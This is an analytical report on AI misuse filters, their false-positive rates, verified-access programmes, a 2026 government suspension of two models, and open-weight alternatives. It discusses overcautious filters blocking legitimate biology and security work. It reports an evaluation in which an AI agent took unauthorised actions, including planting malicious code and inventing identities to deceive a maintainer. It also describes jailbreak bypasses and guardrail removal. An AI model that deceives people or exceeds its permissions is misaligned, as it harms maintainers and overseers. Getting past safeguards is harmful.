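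### Why a good filter mostly flags innocent people

A filter that classifies nearly every request correctly can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags. In a hypothetical example, a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It therefore flags 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged requests are harmful.

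The provider can move the threshold, with results such as these (also invented):

| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | About 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | About 5,000 (0.5%) |
| Low | 99 | 1 | About 20,000 (2%) |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one stops four more harmful requests, but also about 15,000 more legitimate ones, or roughly 3,750 for each harmful one. That may be worthwhile if one of the four would have helped someone make a biological weapon and the 15,000 legitimate requests are still answered by a weaker model. It is much harder to justify if the four requests were for malware that anyone could find with a search engine.

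An average error rate also doesn't show which users the errors affect. Suppose biologists and security engineers send 10,000 of the million requests, and all 5,000 errors at the middle threshold are on those requests. The filter then wrongly flags half of their requests, while the provider can truthfully report an error rate of 0.5%.

Better training can reduce both kinds of error at once, which moving the threshold cannot do. But training takes longer, and Anthropic chose to launch Fable 5 with a broad filter and refine it afterwards. The company argues that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

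### How often the filters are wrong

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes requests that Anthropic meant to catch, so it is not an error rate. It also counts sessions, which may each contain many requests, and is a poor guide to how often the classifiers trigger for people in the affected fields. The system card reports very low rates of wrongful refusal by the model itself, so the classifiers probably cause most of the complaints.

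The clearest evidence of how many early flags were mistakes comes from biology. In August, after Anthropic had rewritten the rules and retrained the classifier, the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic also checked that the new version still generally caught the harmful and dual-use research it targeted. If it did, roughly six in seven of the earlier biology flags were for requests Anthropic considers acceptable, including questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology.

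Professional biologists gained less, because Fable still reroutes a large share of requests about virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design. Anthropic does not recommend it for professional biology research. Anthropic cites captopril as an example of dual use in medicine. Scientists developed this drug for high blood pressure by isolating toxic parts of snake venom.

The loss to medicine could be large, judging by what Anthropic's own scientists did without the filter. Using Mythos 5, they sped up parts of drug design about tenfold and found strong drug candidates for nine of the fourteen proteins they targeted. An outside scientist who asks Fable for the same help will usually get a weaker model, unless Anthropic has approved them for looser filters.

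Security workers have had similar trouble. Soon after the launch, users of Anthropic's coding tool filed public bug reports. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* includes some of their titles. One user reported that Fable 5 had refused to help edit the résumé of an "Application Security Architect". Another asked Anthropic to allow work on management software for laboratories that do no research. These complaints are not a measured sample, but both are consistent with a filter that reacts more to a field's vocabulary than to the task. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, also found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

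The hacking filter can affect ordinary programming too. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so a difference in their scores largely reflects the safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks. Paddo attributes the gap to the hacking safeguards and says the tasks have nothing to do with hacking.

The filters have become stricter at times, as well as more lenient. In late June Anthropic added a classifier to block a newly reported way around the hacking filter, and acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging. In September it gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Requests to Fable 5.1 were still more likely to be flagged than requests to Opus 5.

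Anthropic counts a blocked request as a false positive only if the classifier is "not intended to block" that use. Authorised penetration testing is legitimate work, but Anthropic intends to block it, so stopping a test does not count as an error. The company's false-positive figures can therefore improve without penetration testers getting any more help. Anthropic still tells Fable 5.2 users to expect high fallback rates for hacking in general.

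### Keeping customers' data to catch misuse

A classifier that checks one conversation at a time can miss an attack spread over many. Someone might split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts and send each from a different account. To find such patterns, the provider needs to keep the requests and examine them later.

Anthropic therefore began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including traffic that arrives through other companies' clouds. It announced that the rule would also apply to future models of similar or greater ability. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. However, material flagged as a possible violation can be kept for up to two years, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*.

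Some businesses will not accept this because they have promised customers that no supplier will store their data, or because they do not want their source code on someone else's servers. The Decoder, citing The Verge, reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of Fable 5 over the rule. Microsoft staff could use the other Claude models under terms that barred Anthropic from keeping any data, but Fable 5 did not appear in the menu of their version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant.

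The analyst firm Forrester notes a further concern in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*: the 30 days match a period in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" are now closely related ideas. The match is weak evidence, since the order concerns access to models before release, not customers' conversations. Still, nobody can demand data that a provider never kept, and a customer with trade secrets may reasonably prefer that protection to any promise about how the provider will use the data.

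Retention also benefits customers, since Anthropic uses the stored requests to find and correct false positives. Customers who never trigger the filters lose the most from the rule, because they give up some privacy so that Anthropic can find other people's attacks.

### How well the filters stop misuse

The filters reliably stop people who ask plainly. When Anthropic ran its hacking tests with Fable 5 set to block flagged requests instead of rerouting them, the model made no progress on any task. One outside partner sent it single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none, even when the partner used one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

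Determined attackers are harder to stop because they can try again. If a filter catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes ten attempts has about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer. But a serious attack usually takes many steps, so an attacker would have to get past the filter repeatedly. Testers therefore look above all for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks.

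By the launch, outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in a programme that paid for them, and had found none. UK AISI made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic later counted thousands of hours of testing, including work by governments, private firms and its own staff, without a universal jailbreak. CAISI also tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect an attacker before the damage spreads.

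Narrower bypasses exist. In June, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's new classifier stopped that technique in over 99% of cases. But when Anthropic gave the same work to other models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, many could find the same flaws, and all of them could write the same demonstration.

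That comparison supports Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor, but it also weakens the case for the extra false positives. The filters now flag more harmless requests from programmers in order to block something that an attacker can do with a downloaded model. The tests show that the filters make Fable hard to misuse, but not how many attacks the filters prevented, because an attacker blocked on Fable may succeed with another model.

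A filter is therefore most valuable where the model can do something that nothing else available can. Anthropic's draft scale for rating hacking jailbreaks reflects the same idea. Ratings run from 0 to 4 and depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools rates zero, regardless of the other factors. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it that month would have been serious, but one that led a model to find it today would rate zero because every security scanner already detects it.

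By this reasoning, a provider should keep narrowing its filters as downloadable models catch up, which currently takes months. Anthropic has accepted this principle for flaws that other models can find. It classes these as low-risk but still blocks a large fraction of requests in that class.

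## Who may use the strongest closed models

Customers whose legitimate work keeps triggering the filters can apply for verified access. The provider checks their identity and intended use, then loosens some guardrails. Anthropic and OpenAI have such programmes for computer security and for biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current Mythos, like earlier versions, is the same model as Fable with looser safeguards. OpenAI also gives some approved organisations models specialised for security work.

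### From invitations to applications

Anthropic initially chose the users of Claude Mythos Preview itself. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on sale, because it judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) cites UK AISI tests in which the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, where a player breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text. It was also the first model to complete a particular 32-step simulated network takeover. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave technology and security companies such as Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft access for defensive work, with up to $100 million in usage credits.

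The first group had about 50 members. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It chose organisations whose code would cause a catastrophe if an attacker compromised it, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from more than 15 countries. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names fourteen, all friendly to the United States. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

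By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) put the October total at more than 100,000. The two figures are not directly comparable because the June figure includes only serious flaws.

Security workers outside Glasswing could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the filters on the Opus and Sonnet models but did not include Mythos. On 6 October, Anthropic added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

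OpenAI took applications for access from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it set out to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak.

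### What applicants have to prove

| Tier | Who may apply | What it opens | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Identity, description of the work, account security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | The same, plus evidence of past testing work, staff background checks and company-controlled devices |
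| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The same security controls and more, plus a review involving the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individual adults | Fewer refusals from some general models, for defensive work | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a physical security key |
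| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on penetration tests and exploits | Separate approval and stronger verification |

For Defense Access, an individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants to either company also have to secure their accounts, because anyone who steals a vetted user's login also gets the looser filters. OpenAI requires individuals to give up password sign-in.

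The penetration testers whom Fable refuses need Red Team Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires a company's own testing team to name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted report. An outside testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation, membership of certain industry bodies, or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A firm with none of these must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and document recent work. A freelancer with no registered business cannot apply for this tier.

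Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but Red Team applications currently take longer because of high demand. Rejected applicants can reapply after a week.

Anthropic gives individuals more access than OpenAI does. A lone researcher with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2. The same researcher with Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but not from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI loosens Astra's safeguards only in Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval on top of Red.

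Biologists apply to separate programmes. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the time it launched Mythos 5.1 in September. Researchers can now apply. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. Approval can greatly help a drug designer. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed attached to their targets in laboratory tests, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic describes as typical.

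### What stays in place after approval

Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full to vetted users. In every security tier, it prohibits mass destruction of data, extortion, physical damage and attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic, along with any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval in one field doesn't carry over to another, so a security team with the highest tier is still subject to the ordinary biology filters. Classifiers also still block some work that the tier allows. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, so approved users get standard safeguards until they or their administrators turn it on.

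Anthropic still keeps vetted users' requests by default so that it can look for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a violation. It has exempted some organisations from retention and is developing a system that would store the records in the customer's own cloud, where automated checks could still run. By default, the customer's staff would do any human review. This would address much of the objection to Anthropic holding customers' trade secrets, but it would rely on customers to investigate their own employees.

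Approval normally covers only the applicant's internal work. With separate permission, a firm may use Claude to test a client's systems if its own staff operate the model and review what the client receives. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI bars Daybreak from customer-facing products and refers developers of such products to a separate partner programme. A start-up can therefore use the less restricted models to secure its own code, but can't sell subscriptions to a penetration-testing chatbot built on them.

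### Limits by country and ownership

Applicants must also be in a country that the provider serves. Anthropic and OpenAI do not serve mainland China or Russia. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers' traffic from unsupported countries. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies anywhere that are majority-owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in unsupported regions. It argued that governments such as China's can compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

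Eligibility for Claude depends on location and ownership, not nationality. A Singapore start-up is therefore ineligible if a Beijing company owns 60% of it, even if none of its staff has ever worked in China. It could become eligible if its shareholders changed, but not by moving its office. A Chinese citizen employed by a Canadian-owned firm in Toronto can normally use Claude.

A developer in Shanghai might still reach Claude through a borrowed account or a careless reseller. Any product built that way could stop working as soon as Anthropic noticed, and its owner would have no contract to rely on. The realistic alternatives are a local company's hosted model or a downloaded one.

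Verified access has at times been much narrower than ordinary access. In September, Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available but at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, while it worked with the US government on admitting others. The US government also takes part in reviewing applications for Specialized Access, which is awkward for foreign applicants. A German company that wants to use Claude for the riskiest tests of its own power grid must submit to a review involving another country's government. But most operators need only Defense Access, which does not require this review.

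### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US government briefly imposed a much stricter limit, based on nationality. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used its export-control powers.

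Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

The government had seen Amazon's report on getting past Fable's hacking filter. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) relays reports that the technique gave access to Mythos 5 and made the White House worry about China. Anthropic described a far more modest technique, essentially asking Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws. It later found that weaker models could do the same work, which supports its view that the order was disproportionate. Restricting access by nationality was also a poor way to contain a jailbreak, which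 works just as well for an American criminal. The restriction makes more sense if the aim was to keep the models from China, but the order also shut out Canadians and Anthropic's own engineers.

Access returned in stages:

- **26 June.** The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- **30 June.** The government lifted the export controls on both models.
- **1 July.** Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own services, and said the cloud companies would follow as quickly as possible. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected US organisations, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes.

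Anthropic added the classifier that flagged more harmless code. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, notify the government of significant jailbreaks, and supply computing power for official testing. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

OpenAI faced a milder restriction. The government asked it to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). That limit has since ended, and OpenAI now lets ordinary customers use GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards.

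Developers and executives told The Information that they had been "burned" by building apps on closed models, such as Fable 5, that then disappeared. Fable had been on sale for three days when it disappeared, so few mature products can have depended on it entirely. A product that could switch to Opus 4.8 would have kept running on a weaker model, but one that called only Fable would have failed that Friday evening and stayed down for nearly three weeks unless its developer rewrote it.

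*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would be a heavy burden for a small app with users in thirty countries. Under a similar order, a provider that knew its users' nationalities could keep serving Americans, and the government might find it easier to exclude everyone else.

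### The case for a head start

Anthropic's main argument for vetting is that defenders need time. In June it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. If trusted organisations get such a model first, they can repair their software before attackers have anything comparable. They may not have long, since open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking.

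The head start is useful only if someone fixes the flaws the model finds. In an early collaboration, Anthropic's models found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them highly severe. It has engineers to repair them, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Chmura therefore expected vetting to give well-resourced organisations a temporary advantage, and this has largely happened. In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently, despite the many flaws its partners had found.

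Anthropic has since done more to help people who lack such resources. It offers open-source projects free, regular scans that also propose repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promises $35 million in credits, partly for organisations that patch open-source software. The credits pay for use of the model, but maintainers still need time to check each repair and get users to install it.

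Vetting is also useful without a head start. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that current systems cannot reliably tell whether a biological output is dangerous, so providers should also ask whether they trust the person requesting it. The proposal borrows from banks' checks against money laundering. A qualified biologist can still have bad intentions, so providers need to keep monitoring people after admitting them.

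### Who is left out

Small teams had good reason to complain when Mythos was available only by invitation. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times Glasswing's membership. Defense Access does much to address that complaint for individuals. Even under the earlier version of the programme, a researcher writing for the security website AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved by the afternoon. But that is one person's experience, and new testing firms and companies selling security products still face the stricter rules.

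Exclusion from one programme also matters less when other tools are nearly as good. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests. But such alternatives also weaken the argument for keeping Mythos from legitimate users, because attackers may have them too.

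Independent evaluators look for faults in a provider's product, but the provider decides whether to let them in. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Weeks earlier, the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but a human rejected the code.

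The timing does not show that Anthropic was punishing a critic, though it looks bad. UK AISI had deliberately switched off the hacking safeguards and allowed internet access, and Anthropic paused some outside evaluations while it tightened containment. The restriction of Mythos 5.1 to US organisations may also have played a part. Anthropic commissioned outside tests of Fable 5.1's safeguards, but an evaluator hired by a company is a weaker check than a public body that can publish unwelcome results. Giving a few qualified public institutes a right of access would solve more of this problem than a faster application form.

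Foreign defenders have the strongest complaint about being denied access. A hospital in Lyon may run the same vulnerable software as one in Boston, and an attacker who breaks into either can use what they learn against the other. Keeping the model from the French hospital makes sense only if the added risk of theft or misuse there outweighs the risk of leaving the flaws unrepaired. Glasswing's June expansion followed this reasoning, but the export order then stopped Mythos 5 from reaching the partners abroad.

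The withdrawal also showed that one decision can stop many products at once. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Such a process would give developers more warning, but they could still lose access to the model they use. Developers can reduce the damage by testing a second provider's model in advance or keeping a downloaded model ready. The Information notes that the government would find it hard to stop companies from using open models unless those companies do business with it.

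## What developers gain and take on with open weights

Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model or change it without its owner's knowledge, so a developer who had one ready in June 2026 could have switched to it on the evening Fable 5 became unavailable. The owner can also keep data private, retrain the model freely and decide what it refuses, but has to do much of the work that a closed provider does for its customers.

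### What a downloaded copy offers

A model that stays the same saves work, because companies build prompts, tests and software around one model's behavior. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose company had replaced the model in a working product in the past year, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said more than a month. Customers of a closed provider have to do this work whenever the provider retires a model they use. A developer with its own copy of a model can choose when to do it, and doesn't have to worry that a provider will secretly weaken the answers, as Anthropic briefly planned to do for some AI researchers.

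Requests to a model running on the owner's machines never leave the owner's network. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary in favour of open release, contrasts this technical assurance of privacy with the "parchment guarantees" in closed providers' contracts. A small model can also work without a connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model running on the phone.

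Closed providers decide which models customers may fine-tune and how, but a developer with a copy of an open-weight model can fine-tune it by any method and keep the result. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, according to AI Frontiers. Developers can also train a model to refuse fewer requests, or to refuse more, as a bank might if it wanted an assistant that discussed only accounts.

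Open-weight models are also usually cheaper. Alderson notes in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that dozens of companies host them, generally for less than a tenth of what the leading closed models cost per token (a word or part of a word, the unit providers charge by). But some closed models are cheap too. In coding tests by the data company Databricks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both passed 89.1% of tasks, but Luna cost five cents per task and Opus $1.62. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026), which reports these results, adds that the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3 passed 93.1%.

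Developers who use a hosted copy get the low price but less privacy, because the host sees their data.

### How widely developers use them

Companies that pass requests from many customers to many models publish the best data on adoption:

| Platform | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 31% in early December 2025; 78% in late November 2026 | Just over a quarter |
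| Vercel AI Gateway | 7% in December 2025; 56% in August 2026 | 14% in August |
| Databricks Unity Gateway | 7.3% in July 2026; 30.9% in early November | No comparable figure |

The first row comes from OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). For Vercel, the growth in tokens comes from Gillin's *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026), and the share of spending comes from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). In October, heise online (2026) reported that Vercel's token share had passed 70% for the first time.

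These figures make the shift away from closed models look larger than it is. Agents reread long files at every step, so a few of them can use more tokens than thousands of people chatting. On OpenRouter, agents made 21% of the requests in November but used 79% of the tokens. Developers give much of this bulk work to cheap models and keep paying for closed ones where mistakes have serious consequences. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), Anthropic received at least 72% of spending on coding agents, back-office agents and app generation in June.

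The three datasets also leave out developers who run models on their own machines and customers who go directly to Anthropic or OpenAI. For its June token share, Vercel counted only requests to DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, which were running their own models as online services. Those customers were using open-weight models much as they would use Claude.

*Mozilla Report* (Carey, 2026) describes a survey of 1,494 developers that the research firm SlashData conducted for Mozilla in May. In it, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Large companies have been slower to adopt open models. About one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June. In August, Kulp (2026) reported in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost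 crunches* that such models were still "far from the norm" in business, except in niches such as highly regulated industries. More companies will probably follow. In a Capgemini survey reported in EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026), 58% of the 259 executives who answered the relevant question expected to use open weights more.

### Cost, reliability and the wish for fewer restrictions

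Most companies that explain their switch to open-weight models cite cost. Tinder's technology chief estimated in January that the company would spend about $1 million on AI in 2026, but by July the annual rate was $10 million, and Tinder began sending some users' requests to open-weight models. AT&T, which processes 45 billion tokens a day, runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year. Both examples come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times.

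AT&T uses software that sends each employee's query to the cheapest suitable model, which has cut the cost of coding and some other tasks by up to 56%, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026). Holmes, in *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*, reports that the company plans to hold its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI flat while shifting more of the work to open models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron. The Information reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase similarly kept its AI spending flat by trying GLM 5.2 and Kimi, even though its AI use rose.

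The June withdrawal made reliability a second motive. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* quotes founders who drew this lesson from it, including Haitham Mengad of the music start-up Stems Labs, who had found Fable transformative for his company. But the open-weight share on Vercel was already growing before then, from 7% in December to 11% in April, and it reached 29% in June. Price also seems to explain the recent pause on Databricks, where the share peaked at about 33% in September and then settled near 31% as OpenAI cut its prices sharply. As Le Monde Informatique notes, though, the timing alone does not prove that the price cuts caused the pause.

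There is much less evidence that developers switch to escape refusals. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that roleplay was unexpectedly popular. Some of those users may have wanted stories that closed models refuse to write. However, the study's roleplay category combines adult content with role-playing games and other creative dialogue, and its labels come from an automatic classifier run on a sample of about 0.25% of prompts. Nobody asked the users why they had chosen their model. Developers who leave closed models because of refusals may be the least likely to use a service that keeps records, so there could be more of them than these data suggest.

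### What the licences allow

The licences of open-weight models range from almost unconditional permission to terms that a large cloud company has to negotiate:

| Type of licence | Examples | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash | Keep the copyright and licence notice |
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.8-27B | Keep the notices and mark changed files; includes permission to use the developer's patents |
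| Use restrictions | Llama, Gemma 1 to 3 | Follow a list of prohibited uses |
| Revenue threshold | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max, MiniMax M3 | Sign a separate agreement above a certain revenue |
| Attribution | Kimi K2.6 | Display the model's name in large commercial products |

Some models belong in two rows. MiniMax M3 has both acceptable-use rules and a $20 million threshold, and Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

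The thresholds are aimed at companies that sell access to other people's models. 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese comparison of recent licences, describes Kimi K3's threshold. A company that offers the model to third parties as a service must sign an agreement with Moonshot if its total revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million in any twelve months. Revenue unrelated to Kimi also counts. A start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models therefore doesn't need an agreement, but a large cloud provider needs one before it earns anything from K3. Companies of any size that use the model only internally are exempt.

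Developers have recently both tightened and loosened their terms. MiniMax banned commercial use of M2.7, then allowed it for M3 below the threshold. Alibaba restricts its largest Qwen model but gives away a smaller one under Apache 2.0. Alderson warned that open weights were becoming scarcer and cited Meta, which had stopped releasing its newest models. Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that Meta has since published Muse Spark Open. A company that builds on open weights can't count on the next version having the same terms, but it can keep using the version it has.

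### Enforcing a licence on an unseen copy

Suppose a licence forbids using a model to write malware, and someone uses it that way on a disconnected computer. To enforce the licence, the developer must discover the misuse without any log of the requests. It must also show that its model wrote the code, which usually carries no mark of its origin, identify the person responsible, and find a court with jurisdiction over them. That person may have downloaded an altered copy from a stranger and never seen the original terms. Whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled, and if it does not, a licence that rests on copyright may be weak. Even if a court ordered the person to delete the model, compliance would be hard to verify.

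A revenue threshold is much easier to enforce. A company that sells access to Kimi K3 has to advertise it, and its revenue is often public. According to 虎嗅网, Moonshot has talked with hosts including DigitalOcean and Microsoft about taking up to 30% of the revenue. The sums may be small so far. SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, well below K3's threshold.

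Use restrictions in open-weight licences still influence lawful businesses, as closed providers' policies do. A listed company's lawyers will read the licence before a product launches, and its customers may ask about it.

### Legitimate work that refusals block

Refusals can block lawful work. Fable will not write the exploits that authorised penetration testers need unless they have verified access. A team that trains software to detect extremist recruitment needs many example messages. Real ones may be scarce or private, and a model that could write realistic substitutes may refuse. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is illegal to generate in many countries even for training detection software. Anthropic's and Google's bans on explicit content also restrict novelists and developers of adult fiction apps.

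WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes further uses for models without guardrails. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says they can help catch bad actors and support security research. Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre, says police may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

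Some refusals protect a government from criticism. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, avoided questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. The American search company Perplexity fine-tuned the model to answer them and published the result the following month as R1 1776. It could do this without DeepSeek's help because the weights were public and the MIT licence allowed changes.

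These examples show that people have good reasons to change what a model refuses, but few of those reasons require a model that refuses nothing. Schwartz and Hunter are experienced, but they describe possible uses and give no figures for how many users need them or how a more selectively tuned model would perform. Perplexity wanted to remove political censorship, which does not require a model that helps build bombs, and a model for novelists can write sex scenes and still refuse to design a virus.

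Anthropic's verified access is the best evidence that changing only some safeguards can be enough, because approved penetration testers work with the ordinary biology filters still on. Some testers may not need to modify an open-weight model at all, since Kimi K3 attempts exploits with its safeguards in place.

Safety evaluators have a stronger case for removing all guardrails, because they may need to measure what a model can do without them. A team that studies many kinds of abuse might also encounter refusals in too many areas to correct one by one. For most other users, complete removal is mainly convenient, because selective tuning requires suitable examples and careful testing. That is a fair reason for a small team with little money, but its model will then also help with things the team never needed.

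A programmer who develops guardrail-removal software also objects to guardrails on principle, telling NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable and that this stifles intellectual life. The complaint is reasonable when models refuse to discuss politics or write fiction, but much less persuasive when they refuse to give instructions that could help someone kill large numbers of people.

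### What the developer takes on

A developer who runs an open-weight model has to replace the safeguards that a closed provider would have run around its model. Someone who builds a homework helper for children needs a classifier for questions about self-harm, a way to handle abusive users and a person to respond to what the classifier flags. Meta and OpenAI publish classifiers that developers can run themselves, but the developer has to choose the threshold and deal with the errors. Monitoring also undermines privacy, one of the reasons for self-hosting, because detecting abuse requires the developer to keep sensitive records of what users ask, which someone could steal.

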